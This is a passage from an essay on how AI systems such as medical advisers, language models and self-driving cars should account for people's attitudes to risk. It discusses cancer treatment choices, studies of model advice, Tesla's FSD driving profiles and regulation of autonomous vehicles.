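A patient choosing between two treatments can be in the same position as Kate with her two flights, except that years of life are at stake instead of hours. Suppose surgery for a certain cancer kills 10% of patients at once and gives the rest another 8 years, while radiotherapy gives every patient another 6.8 years. Suppose also that patients live equally well after either treatment. A system that ranks treatments by life expectancy will put surgery first, because it gives 7.2 years on average.

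Suppose, however, that the patient's utility is the square root of the years she has left, so each further year adds less than the one before. Surgery then has an expected utility of 0.9 × √8, or about 2.55, the same as 6.48 years for certain. She prefers radiotherapy, although it gives her less time on average. She would choose surgery only if it killed fewer than about 8% of patients, whereas a risk-neutral patient would choose it at any death rate below 15%. If the death rate is between those two figures, we can't tell which treatment is right for a patient from survival data alone, because the answer also depends on the patient's attitude to risk.

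### The lung cancer study

Surgery for lung cancer may offer better five-year survival and a longer life expectancy than radiotherapy, but the patient first has to survive the operation. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer and found them quite averse to any risk of immediate death. They combined these attitudes with the survival figures for each treatment and concluded that radiotherapy was the better choice for several of the patients.

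*The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* (Bursztajn and Hamm, 1982) describes how patients in the interviews chose between two alternatives, one of them a gamble with a 50% chance of immediate death. The patient in the invented example would find 4 years of life for certain exactly as good as an even chance of 16 years or immediate death. From her answers about different lengths of life, an analyst can work out her utility for each length, and then the expected utility of either treatment.

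*Fallacy of the Five-Year Survival in Lung Cancer* argues against judging treatments by the share of patients still alive after five years. That measure treats a death on the operating table the same as a death after four years and eleven months, which hardly any patient would. Life expectancy reflects the time between them, but only by averaging survival across patients. Pauker and McNeil (1981) therefore criticised both measures for ignoring patients' preferences.

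Patients can also reject the treatment with the best survival for reasons that have little to do with risk. Radiation for cancer of the larynx preserves normal or nearly normal speech, but only 30% to 40% of patients survive three years, fewer than after surgery. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, all firefighters or business executives, and estimated that about 20% would choose radiation to keep their voices. The volunteers who would choose radiation are more like Tate, who dislikes the food at restaurant A, than like Kate.

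If each gamble in the interviews offers either some years of life or none, a patient with square-root utility will give the same answers as one who, like the miser, values every year equally but has the risk function r(p) = p². Suppose that a failed operation leaves people with two years to live instead of killing them at once. Surgery is then as good as 7.22 certain years for the patient with square-root utility and 6.86 for the other. If radiotherapy gives 7 years, the first patient should have surgery and the second should have radiotherapy, even though they gave the same answers.

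If one treatment keeps more patients alive than another at every point in time, anybody who simply wants to live longer should choose it, whatever their attitude to risk. *Surgery Versus Radiation for Stage 1A NSCLC in Nonagenarians* reports registry figures for people aged 90 and over with early lung cancer. After one year, 86.9% of surgery patients and 82.7% of radiation patients were alive, and after five years, 38.3% and 23.2% were. Given these figures, caution could favour radiation only if surgery had the lower survival rate at some point in the first year, most likely in the weeks after the operation. But nobody assigned these patients to treatments at random, and surgeons may have operated on the fitter ones.

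### Risk neutrality in quality-adjusted life years

Health economists usually compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health as some fraction of 1. If a treatment has possible results with probabilities pᵢ, each giving tᵢ years at quality qᵢ, its value is

Expected QALYs = p₁·q₁·t₁ + p₂·q₂·t₂ + … + pₙ·qₙ·tₙ

If patients live at a quality of 0.8 after both treatments in the invented example, surgery gives 5.76 QALYs and radiotherapy 5.44. Surgery gives more QALYs whenever the quality weight is the same for both treatments, because QALYs are proportional to the number of years lived. The standard calculation is therefore risk-neutral about length of life, and treats an even chance of 16 years or immediate death as equal to 8 years for certain. Many versions also discount later years, which incidentally makes them slightly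 risk-averse. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, however, surgery still gives more QALYs, and the same rate applies to every patient, whatever their attitude to risk.

Risk neutrality also affects the quality weights. Researchers can measure a weight with a standard gamble, by asking what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be as good as living in a poorer state of health for certain. They can also use a time trade-off, by asking how many years in full health would be as good as ten in the poorer state. Suppose a patient's utility for t years is 0.9 × √t in the poorer state and √t in full health. The standard gamble gives a weight of 0.9. In the time trade-off, 8.1 healthy years would be as good to her as ten in the poorer state, which gives a weight of 0.81. The two methods would agree for a risk-neutral patient.

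A health service has good reason to use the calculation when planning for many patients. If 10,000 people have the surgery, they will live for a combined total of close to 72,000 years, compared with 68,000 after radiotherapy, and the service faces almost no risk about that total. But each patient has the operation only once, so a system that uses the same formula to advise one patient is dealing with that patient's risk rather than the health service's.

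### McDougall's argument and its critics

IBM's Watson for Oncology used a patient's medical record to rank treatments, which it coloured green for recommended, amber for worth considering and red for not recommended. Oncologists at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it. McDougall (2019) objected in *Computer knows best?* that it ranked treatments by disease-free survival, and so prioritised a longer life, a value the individual patient had not chosen. Doctors and patients might also mistake the ranking for the right answer without noticing that it depended on a value.

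McDougall thinks that even if doctor and patient can still discuss the patient's values once they have the list, the patient is reduced to reacting to a ranking based on somebody else's values. She proposes a "value-flexible" system, which would rank the options by the particular patient's values.

The values she has in mind are mainly goals, as when one terminally ill patient wants palliative care and another wants more chemotherapy. Her argument applies equally to attitudes to risk, but a value-flexible system would have to ask about them separately. Two patients could both say they want to live as long as possible and still need different treatments, because one will accept a 10% risk of dying in surgery and the other won't.

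In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Di Nucci raised three objections. One is that Watson used machine learning and did not count as AI. This makes little difference here, because a ranking that ignores the patient is a problem whatever produced it. Another is that machine learning is especially good at personalising advice, and could take account of a patient's values better than an overworked oncologist. McDougall could accept this, because she wants developers to build systems that do so.

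Di Nucci's more serious objection is that giving advice differs from making a decision. Respect for autonomy requires that patients take part in the decision, but not in preparing the evidence for it. Including their point of view in the calculation might even make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. Di Nucci also points out that undue pressure from advisers was a concern long before doctors used computers. Debrabander and Mertes (2021) later revisited the exchange in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*.

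The distinction is sound, but ranking treatments takes more than evidence. In the invented example, the evidence is that surgery kills one patient in ten and gives the others 1.2 years more than radiotherapy would. Ranking the two treatments also requires deciding how much the one death matters compared with the other nine patients' extra years. A system that ranks by the average makes that decision as a risk-neutral patient would. To keep its advice purely medical, it has to present the survival figures without ranking the treatments. If it does rank them, it should use the patient's own attitude to risk and say what it took that attitude to be. It could make the ranking transparent by showing how the order changes for a more cautious or more daring patient.

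### Telling a language model how much risk a patient accepts

A doctor using a language model can type in what the patient has said about risk. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether this changes the advice by giving four models two cases based on the notes of American Medicaid patients. One patient was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case ended either with a note that the patient had stated no preference or with one of twelve statements, two of which were about risk. In one of these two, the patient was "willing to take higher risks for a chance at better outcomes", and in the other, the patient preferred "the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller".

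Each model recommended a treatment and scored how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). The table adds Basu's reported average shifts to each model's starting score.

| Model | No preference stated | Patient accepts more risk | Patient prefers safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
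| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

All four models changed their scores in the right direction for both patients. Their scores differed most, by up to 1.5 points, before they were given any information about the patient's preferences. They all averaged 4 for the patient who accepted risk, and they differed by at most one point for the patient who preferred safety. So when a patient says nothing about risk, the treatment depends most on which model the clinic uses.

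Basu draws a less favourable conclusion. The models always reported taking the patient's values into account, but on average they shifted their scores by only 13% to 27% of the maximum. (Basu's text also gives 3% to 7%, which does not match the paper's tables.) However, those averages cover all twelve statements, including a request to hear every option, which gives no reason to treat a patient more or less aggressively. The statements about risk had some of the largest effects.

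The test was small. Basu ran each combination once, and two runs with the risk-tolerant patient produced unusable output, so the scores for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro in that column come from a single case each. The models also scored their own advice, so a model's score could rise when the prompt described a patient who accepts risk, even if the recommended treatment stayed much the same. Extra instructions to GPT-5.2 made little difference. Asking it to list the patient's values before answering slightly reduced the average shift, and asking it to score the options in a decision matrix increased it, but neither effect was statistically significant.

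An experiment of this design also cannot show whether the models moved by the right amount, because "higher risks" is not quantified. A stricter test would give a model the survival odds and the patient's answers to questions about a few gambles, and vary the death rate of the surgery. The advice should switch to radiotherapy at a death rate of about 8% for the patient with square-root utility in the invented example, and at 15% for a risk-neutral patient.

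Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, ran a much larger experiment, though not on risk. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with the help of a language model and had physicians review them. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Twenty-five physicians answered each dilemma once, and twelve models answered each one ten times. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet in 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians.

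The dilemmas set principles such as autonomy and the avoidance of harm against each other, so they are only indirect evidence about risk. The models also differed from one another, and most had priorities within the range that Chandak and colleagues found among the physicians. But if each model is as consistent about risk as it was in these dilemmas, everyone who consults it will get the same default. A patient who seeks a second opinion from another doctor may well encounter a different attitude to risk, but would rarely do so by asking the same model again.

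### Can frightened patients say how much risk they accept?

An interview or a typed statement is useful only if patients can say how much risk they accept, and Bursztajn and Hamm questioned whether they can. Soon after a diagnosis, fear and denial can make patients either more or less cautious than they would otherwise be. The questions may also distort the answers. People may react more strongly to a 50% chance of dying immediately than to a 50% chance of dying in a week. A patient whose principles forbid suicide may refuse any gamble on immediate death, and so appear more risk-averse than she is. Another may think it good to die quickly and with dignity in an operation, but cannot express that in a gamble whose only prize is more time alive. In their later study of speech, McNeil and colleagues replaced immediate death with death within a few months.

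The way a doctor presents the odds also matters. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, gave people the results of surgery and radiation for lung cancer in different forms. In all three groups studied, one of which consisted of 238 ambulatory patients, surgery was substantially more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living instead of the chance of dying. It was also more attractive when people knew which treatment was which, so what looks like an attitude to risk may partly be a feeling about surgery or radiation itself.

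Breyer and Fuchs (1982), in *Risk Attitudes in Health*, asked 325 outpatients in California about hypothetical treatments and analysed the answers of those who were consistent. Offered either a certain period of relief from headaches or an uncertain one that was equally long on average, 65% chose the certain relief. When the headaches were instead a side effect, and the choice was between a certain and an uncertain period of pain, 67% chose the uncertain one. This pattern could make framing even more powerful. Neither tendency was overwhelming, however, and the uncertain relief needed to be only about 18% longer on average for respondents to divide evenly between the two options.

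A lung cancer patient can think of the years after treatment as a gain compared with dying soon, or as a loss compared with a normal lifespan. If the same pattern holds for years of life, she will be cautious when she thinks of them as a gain and daring when she thinks of them as a loss, although the odds are identical. Answers to questions about life expectancy also depend on impatience, which is why Breyer and Fuchs avoided such questions. A patient who cares far more about the next two years than about later ones will, like a risk-averse patient, avoid surgery that might kill her now. Radiotherapy may still be the right advice for her, but a system that recorded her as generally risk-averse could advise her badly on other matters.

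The effects of fear and framing would be a strong reason to ignore what patients say about risk if there were an undistorted alternative. Ranking treatments by average survival isn't one, because it would replace the patient's attitude to risk, which she may hold only out of fear, with one she may never have held. The rule of informed consent already allows a competent patient to refuse surgery, even though she is frightened and her doctor had to frame the odds somehow. If fear and framing were enough to disqualify her attitude to risk, they would also be enough to disqualify her refusal, which few people would accept.

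Consent requires that the patient understands the choice, so the system should check her answers before relying on them. It should state the odds both as survival and as death, and ask again on another day. Bursztajn and Hamm recommend using more than one method of questioning, in a supportive conversation that helps the patient feel secure enough to express her more mature values. If her answers agree, the system should follow them, however cautious they are. If she chooses surgery when told that nine in ten survive and radiotherapy when told that one in ten dies, she has no settled attitude for the system to copy. It should then show her both answers and leave the choice to her and her doctor.

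### Patients who cannot be asked

An unconscious patient, or one with advanced dementia, cannot answer any of these questions. Doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have chosen. Bioethicists call this substituted judgment, and it is a form of deference to the patient. As Basu mentions, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised patient preference predictor in 2024. It would estimate what the patient would have chosen from data about them, which might include their earlier treatment decisions or their writing. Earp and colleagues argued that the idea is technically feasible and ethically desirable.

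A system can predict one of a patient's choices correctly without capturing the attitude to risk behind it. Suppose a predictor has learned that the patient in the invented example would refuse surgery with a 10% death rate. If surgeons halve that rate, surgery becomes worth 7.22 sure years to her, more than the 6.8 she would get from radiotherapy, and the predictor will be wrong if it still predicts that she will refuse. It would have to estimate how she weighs the risk of early death against extra years. Few people have made enough life-or-death choices to reveal that, so it would probably have to rely on weaker evidence, such as how she handled her savings or what similar people choose.

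Evidence about similar people can mislead even if it is accurate. Breyer and Fuchs found that schooling was the most important correlate of attitudes to risk in health, and that people with more schooling were closer to risk-neutral. A predictor that relied on this might recommend surgery for a graduate and radiotherapy for somebody who left school early, even if both had the same cancer and the same odds. If 70% of similar patients would refuse surgery, a predictor that always answers "refuse" is right 70% of the time but wrong about every patient who would accept it. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that a predictor's answers depend on each patient's own attitude to risk.

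The predictor would be more useful if it estimated the highest death rate at which the patient would still have accepted surgery, and gave a range. If the range is 11% to 14%, surgery with a 10% death rate suits her. If it is 6% to 12%, the data don't show whether she would have accepted surgery. Buchak's principle of choosing as if an unknown person had the most cautious reasonable attitude would then favour radiotherapy. But her relatives may know something that the data don't contain, such as how she spoke about a friend's operation, and the doctors should ask them before applying the principle.

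## A self-driving car set to drive cautiously or assertively

Tesla lets owners set their cars to drive assertively from a touchscreen menu, which is about the most explicit control consumers have over how much risk a machine takes for them. An owner who chooses this setting endangers people in other cars and on the pavement as well as themselves, whereas a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life.

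### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In October 2021 Tesla let drivers choose between three styles called Chill, Average and Assertive. According to InsideEVs, the choice affected the distance to the car ahead, how often the car changed lanes to gain speed, how it responded to yellow lights, and whether it made rolling stops (passing a stop sign without fully stopping). Chill kept a longer distance and changed lanes less, while the other two allowed rolling stops. TechSpot's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta offers automated driving profiles* describes a video of one route driven in all three styles. The reviewer noticed little difference between them, though the route was mostly quiet side roads.

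In October 2025, version 14 of the software replaced these styles with a menu that soon had five profiles. The table combines the short descriptions in Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, with the company's release notes.

| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Under the speed limit | More conservative than Chill |
| Chill | No description | Slower lanes, very few changes |
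| Standard | Normal, matching the traffic | No description |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent changes than Hurry |

Drivers can no longer choose exactly how far above the speed limit the car will go, and the scroll wheel they used for this now only switches between profiles. More assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds, according to the release notes reproduced in Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025). A driver who wants brisk lane changes but no speeding therefore has no suitable profile. In August 2026 Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, all but ruled out bringing the old setting back, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026). Some owners complained that Standard was too fast and others that Mad Max sometimes drove below the limit. Software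 updates also kept changing how the profiles behaved.

Tesla's choice of driving settings is an example of the menu of fixed attitudes, one of the seven arrangements listed for a personal assistant. But Tesla gives drivers only a name and a one-sentence description for each setting, not the published record that Clatterbuck and colleagues wanted for each version. An update can also change how the car drives in a setting without changing the setting's name.

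### What a gap in traffic is worth

A car waiting to turn across traffic has to decide which gap is long enough. Waiting for a longer gap costs time. Taking a shorter one makes a crash more likely, and perhaps more severe, because the oncoming car has less room to brake. A planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's next move, can put all this on one scale:

Cost of accepting a gap of g seconds = W(g) + P(g) × S

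Here W is the average wait in seconds, P is the chance of a crash, and S is its severity, measured in seconds a person would give up to avoid it. If cars pass at random at a rate of q per second, the average wait is (e^(qg) − qg − 1)/q.

Suppose Nate and Kate each want to turn across a road where a car passes every 2.8 seconds on average. Both consider a crash as bad as losing a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The crash rates in the table are invented.

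| Shortest gap accepted | Average wait | Crashes per million turns | Cost to Nate | Cost to Kate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 5 seconds | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| 5 seconds | 9 seconds | 8 | 17 | 25 |
| 6 seconds | 15 seconds | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| 7 seconds | 24 seconds | 1 | 25 | 26 |

Nate and Kate agree about the odds and about how much time and safety matter, but they have different attitudes to risk. Nate is risk-neutral, so he adds the average wait to the average loss from crashes and wants the car to go at five seconds. Kate's risk function, r(p) = p², gives a safe turn a weight of (1 − P)² instead of 1 − P, where P is the chance of a crash. When P is tiny, this is almost the same as counting the chance of a crash twice, so she wants the car to wait for six seconds.

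With a risk function of r(p) = pᵏ, a small chance of a crash is weighted at about k times its actual probability. In this example, a rider wants the six-second gap once k passes 1.2 and the seven-second gap once k passes 4.5. The second threshold is far above 2.5, which roughly matches Buchak's suggested limit. Riders who differ only in their attitude to risk would therefore want gaps within about a second of each other. If real drivers want styles as different as Sloth and Mad Max, they probably also disagree about how bad it is to wait or how likely a crash is.

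Repetition mostly removed Kate's caution about dinner, but it has much less effect here. Suppose she makes three such turns a day for about 45 years, or about 50,000 turns, and applies her risk function to the total. Taking the five-second gap each time would be as bad for her as losing about 1.14 million seconds, and waiting for the six-second gap as bad as losing about 1.03 million, so she still prefers to wait. Crashes are so rare that luck still matters over a lifetime of driving. It may average out for a manufacturer with many cars, which is the point of view from which Thoma considers a lane change.

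### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Copying Kate's own driving might not give her the gap she would want as a passenger. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, Chandrayee Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested whether people prefer a car that drives as they do. Fifteen people drove through several traffic situations in a simulator and later rode in a simulated autonomous car that used different driving styles, including an aggressive style, a defensive one and their own. They tended to prefer a style significantly more defensive than their own. They also tended to prefer whichever style they believed was theirs, although their actual driving was usually more aggressive. Their preferences also varied with the traffic situation.

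The study tested only fifteen people, in a simulator, where nobody was late for work or in danger of being hurt. Later studies partly support the result. Craig and Nojoumian surveyed people for *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?* (2021) and found that they generally wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. But when Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems (2018) had 20 younger and 20 older drivers ride in a simulator, only the younger ones were more comfortable with styles close to their own. The older drivers preferred unfamiliar styles, which tended to be faster than their own. In *MAVERIC* (2023), Schrum and colleagues built a system that imitates a person's driving and can make it more or less aggressive. Across two studies with 54 people, how much someone liked a car that drove as they did depended on their personality and on how similar to themselves they thought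 the car was.

The older drivers show why copying someone's driving differs from copying their attitude to risk. People whose reactions have slowed may leave more room to keep the danger at a level they accept. A car that reacts quickly can leave less room without increasing the danger. In the example above, a car that halved the crash rate at every gap length would change Kate's best choice from six seconds to five, although she would be as cautious as before. A car that had learned only that she waits for a six-second gap would keep doing so, even though a five-second gap would now suit her better.

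People might want a car to drive more gently than they do for several reasons. A passenger can't anticipate or correct the car's next move, so the same manoeuvre may feel more dangerous than it would at the wheel. A driver may also enjoy speed in a way that a passenger doesn't. Or people may think they drive too fast and want a car that drives more slowly. In all these cases, deferring to riders still means giving them the driving style they want, and copying their own driving is a poor way to find out what that is. Other researchers try to infer attitudes to risk from simulator driving, but they would have to separate a driver's attitude to risk from their skill, haste and pleasure in driving.

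It is better to let people ride in several styles on real journeys, show them the crash figures, and then ask which they prefer. Comfort alone is a bad guide to danger, since a passenger who notices hard braking still can't feel the difference between three and eight crashes in a million turns.

### Risks that a rider cannot accept for other people

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 14 metres in front of a car in a 30 km/h zone. The car begins braking after one second and slows at 7 metres per second squared. If it was travelling at 30 km/h, it stops just short of the pedestrian. If it was travelling at 33 km/h, it hits them at about 15 km/h, and at 45 km/h it hits them at about 42 km/h. The passenger may have been happy to accept the extra risk in return for arriving earlier, but the pedestrian never agreed to it and gains nothing from it.

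The user's attitude to risk deserves only limited deference here. The case for deference rests on the user's own good and autonomy, and neither gives the user a right to choose how much danger a stranger faces. Drivers always impose some risk on others, and most people accept this because they benefit from driving or from deliveries by road. But that benefit gives them reason to accept the ordinary risks of careful driving, and hardly those of an assertive setting that a driver chose to get home faster.

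Counting the harm to a stranger in the oncoming car changes the best gap even for a risk-neutral rider. The table of gaps included only the harm to the person in the turning car. If a crash would be equally bad for somebody in the oncoming car, the total harm is equivalent to two million seconds. The expected loss is then 25 seconds for the five-second gap and 21 seconds for the six-second gap. Nate's car should wait for the same gap as Kate's, even though his attitude to risk has not changed.

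### Rolling stops and the Mad Max profile

American regulators first limited these settings in 2022, over rolling stops. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers 53,822 cars. FSD could take these cars through an all-way stop without stopping, at up to 5.6 mph, if seven conditions were met. The driver had to have enabled the function in the profile settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at below 5.6 mph. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Finally, it needed a clear enough view, and every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

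Tesla introduced the rolling-stop function in October 2020. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it agreed to disable the function for everyone through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries that the function had caused.

The conditions for a rolling stop required only that the car detect nobody, so it could roll through when its cameras had missed a cyclist, the person who most needs it to stop fully. This weakens one argument Tesla could have made, that stopping at an empty intersection protects nobody, though Tesla could also have argued that many people roll through stop signs themselves. The lack of crashes is weak evidence without a count of how often the cars used the function. Even a million rolling stops without a crash would be statistically compatible with a true rate of about three crashes per million.

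NHTSA's response to Mad Max has been milder. The agency had already opened an investigation into about 2.9 million cars with FSD on 7 October 2025, nine days before a Tesla commentator posted the release note introducing the profile. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. Most reports concerned cars that ran red lights or entered the wrong lane. Later that month, NHTSA said it was asking Tesla for information about Mad Max. Carrier Management (2025) quotes the agency as saying that the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving and for obeying traffic laws.

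NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla in December, does not mention Mad Max. The alleged defect it describes covers traffic signals, signs, lane markings and railway crossings, but the examples do not include speeding. For each incident, NHTSA asked for the software version but not the profile the driver had selected. Unless the vehicle logs record the profile, Tesla's answers may not show whether cars break the law more often when using assertive profiles. Tesla was still preparing some of those answers in March 2026, when NHTSA gave it more time (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026).

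In version 15, which Tesla began releasing to early testers in November 2026, the faster profiles also monitor the driver's attention less strictly, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins*. This seems backwards, because a driver has less time to correct a mistake at a higher speed. The same version can slow down for speed cameras, but if the driver cancels this twice at one camera, the car stops slowing there. The car thus learns how much risk of a fine its driver will take, but the danger to a pedestrian is much the same before and after the camera.

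A carmaker can leave responsibility with the driver only when there is a driver. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) estimates that there are about 1,000 of these taxis and lists no crashes. The allegation is unproven, but if it is true, Tesla would be responsible for the speeding, because nobody in the car chose the speed.

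### Europe's limit on speeding

European drivers of the same system could let the car exceed the speed limit by a set margin of up to 50%, which allowed 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. In September 2026 the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* that the function was unlawful. Germany then made a lower margin a condition of its support for approval across the European Union.

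On 3 November the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved a maximum margin of 10%. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that the margin also resets to zero whenever the car starts, and that the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. Ten European countries, including the Netherlands, accept the Dutch approval. At least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65% of the EU's population, must agree before it applies in the rest of the EU. They may vote on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

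Clatterbuck and colleagues call this arrangement deference with guardrails. The driver chooses a margin, but the regulator sets its maximum. It also matters that the margin returns to zero, because the driver then has to decide to speed on each journey, whereas an American driver who once chose Mad Max gets it again next time.

The RDW allows a margin because exceeding the limit may sometimes be necessary for safety and the flow of traffic. Lautier reports in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* that Sweden wants no margin, and that a Belgian pedestrian-safety group had found the system speeding on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches it tested. The RDW's reason is plausible on a motorway, where a slow car may force others to change lanes. It is much weaker on a street where people cross on foot, and Sweden has the better case there. In the braking example, 33 km/h is far better than 45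 km/h, but the car still hits someone it would have missed at 30.

### The careful and competent driver

Cars that need no supervision require a different approach, since there may be no driver to hold responsible. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for these cars. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that the roads are safer with them than without them. To be authorised, a vehicle must also be able to drive with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The Act would not treat supervised FSD as self-driving. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

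The standard comes from existing law, under which a person drives carelessly if their driving is worse than one would expect from a competent and careful driver. It is stricter than average driving, which includes that of people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is also the same whoever is in the car. In Thoma's terms it is a required view, at least where other people are in danger.

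A standard of this kind still leaves riders some choice. If a careful and competent driver would wait for a six-second gap, Nate can't have a car that accepts five seconds, but a more anxious rider could have one that waits for seven. Riders could also choose gentler braking or a slower lane.

But somebody has to turn "careful and competent" into specific gaps, speeds and crash rates. A manufacturer could also pass a test of average safety by offering a very gentle profile that most customers use and a reckless one that few choose. Regulators should therefore apply the standard to each profile separately, because the good record of the other profiles doesn't protect a cyclist beside a car in its most assertive one.

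If a car meets the standard, the Act protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and makes an authorised company responsible instead. If the company decides how much risk the car takes, it should be responsible for the result. This division is more coherent than the American one, where drivers remain responsible for speeding but can no longer set a maximum speed.

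### When caution does harm

An over-cautious car can also harm other people, most simply by delaying them, so concern for others doesn't always favour waiting. Suppose another car is always waiting behind Nate's and loses as much time as he does. If the planner counts that delay along with the harm to both sides in a crash, the total is 34 for the five-second gap and 36 for the six-second gap, so the shorter gap is best again.

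Some of the harm is physical. Favarò and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, found that the most common type of accident was a rear-end collision, usually with another driver hitting the automated car from behind. One likely reason is that these cars stopped or slowed where a human driver would have kept going. Crash reports can't show how often this was the cause, and drivers who follow too closely share the blame. Driverless taxis that stop when they are unsure can also block the road. By August 2023 the San Francisco fire department had recorded more than 50 incidents in which driverless taxis got in its way.

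The evidence that driving slowly is itself dangerous is weaker. In 1964 the American researcher David Solomon found that cars travelling well below or well above the average speed on rural highways crashed more often. But his slow group included cars that had slowed to turn, and later work that excluded turning cars found a much weaker effect. In Adelaide, Kloeden and colleagues (1997) compared the speeds of 151 cars in injury crashes with those of 604 other cars in the same 60 km/h zones. They found no increase in risk for the slower cars, while each 5 km/h above 60 roughly doubled the risk. At that rate, driving 10% over the limit in such a zone would more than double the risk for a human driver, though the increase might be smaller for a machine that reacts faster.

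The worry about over-caution is a good reason to stop cars from braking without cause or freezing in the road, but a poor one for letting them speed. Trying to prevent needless braking can also be dangerous if the software can't tell which braking is needless. Uber had programmed the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 to hold back hard braking for one second after detecting a hazard, in case it was a false alarm. As a result, the car lost a second in which it could have been slowing down.

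## One decision rule for a whole fleet of machines

The rule for how long a self-driving car waits for a gap in traffic applies to every car that runs the software. A human driver deciding for one car may meet a particular danger once in a lifetime, while the manufacturer's cars may meet it thousands of times. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma argues that this difference can change how much caution is reasonable, even if everyone agrees on the odds and on how bad each result would be.

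On this account, a machine that can't bear moral responsibility acts as a proxy for some human being, and the moral proxy problem is to determine which one. The machine could stand in for what Thoma calls a low-level agent, such as its user or the driver or rescue coordinator whose decisions it has taken over. It could also stand in for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator who controls many copies at once. Hardly anyone had that much control before such machines existed. Lawmakers can set a speed limit, for example, but they can't control what thousands of drivers do in the moment before a crash.

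### Two cases in which caution seems reasonable

A rescue centre has one team and has heard of two fatal accidents. At Accident 1 the team is certain to save one person. At Accident 2 it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Every life counts equally, and the centre cannot toss a coin to give all the victims a chance.

Sending the team to Accident 2 would save 1.5 people on average, so a risk-neutral centre sends it there, and would do so at any chance of success above one in three. Kate, with r(p) = p², values Accident 2 at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives and chooses the certain rescue. She would need a chance of at least 58% to choose Accident 2. Thoma expects many human coordinators to make Kate's choice even after careful thought, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. Readers who disagree may find the choice easier to accept if the chance at Accident 2 is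 only 34%. Going there would still save slightly more people on average, 1.02, but it would be hard to blame a coordinator who made sure of saving one.

In the second case, a self-driving car is approaching a person who is stumbling at the roadside, while a car with two passengers comes up from behind in the other lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing both passengers in the other car. Its own passenger is safe either way. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 if it stays and 0.002 if it changes lanes, so a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma suggested in a seminar talk that a driver might reasonably stay to avoid the risk of killing two people, simply because they give more weight to the worst outcomes.

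That takes a particular kind of caution, which Kate does not have. Her risk function roughly doubles the weight of any very small chance of disaster, so it doubles both figures and she still changes lanes. With r(p) = pᵏ, k would have to be about 480 for staying to look better, and Buchak's suggested limit is near 2.5. But another driver might have r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p), which weights the worst result by the square root of its probability. The 0.3% chance then gets a weight of 5.5% and the 0.1% chance gets 3.2%. Staying counts as 0.055 deaths and changing as 0.063, so this driver stays. Yet the function is not extreme by Buchak's measure, because it puts 71% of the weight on the worse half of the results, less than Kate's 75%.

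Some of this caution may be a mistake. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that it can be hard to tell whether someone is giving small probabilities special weight or reasoning about them badly. A driver might also stay on course because steering into somebody seems worse than failing to steer away, a reason that has nothing to do with risk. For both reasons, the rescue case is the better test of the argument.

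### A hundred rescues and 100,000 lane changes
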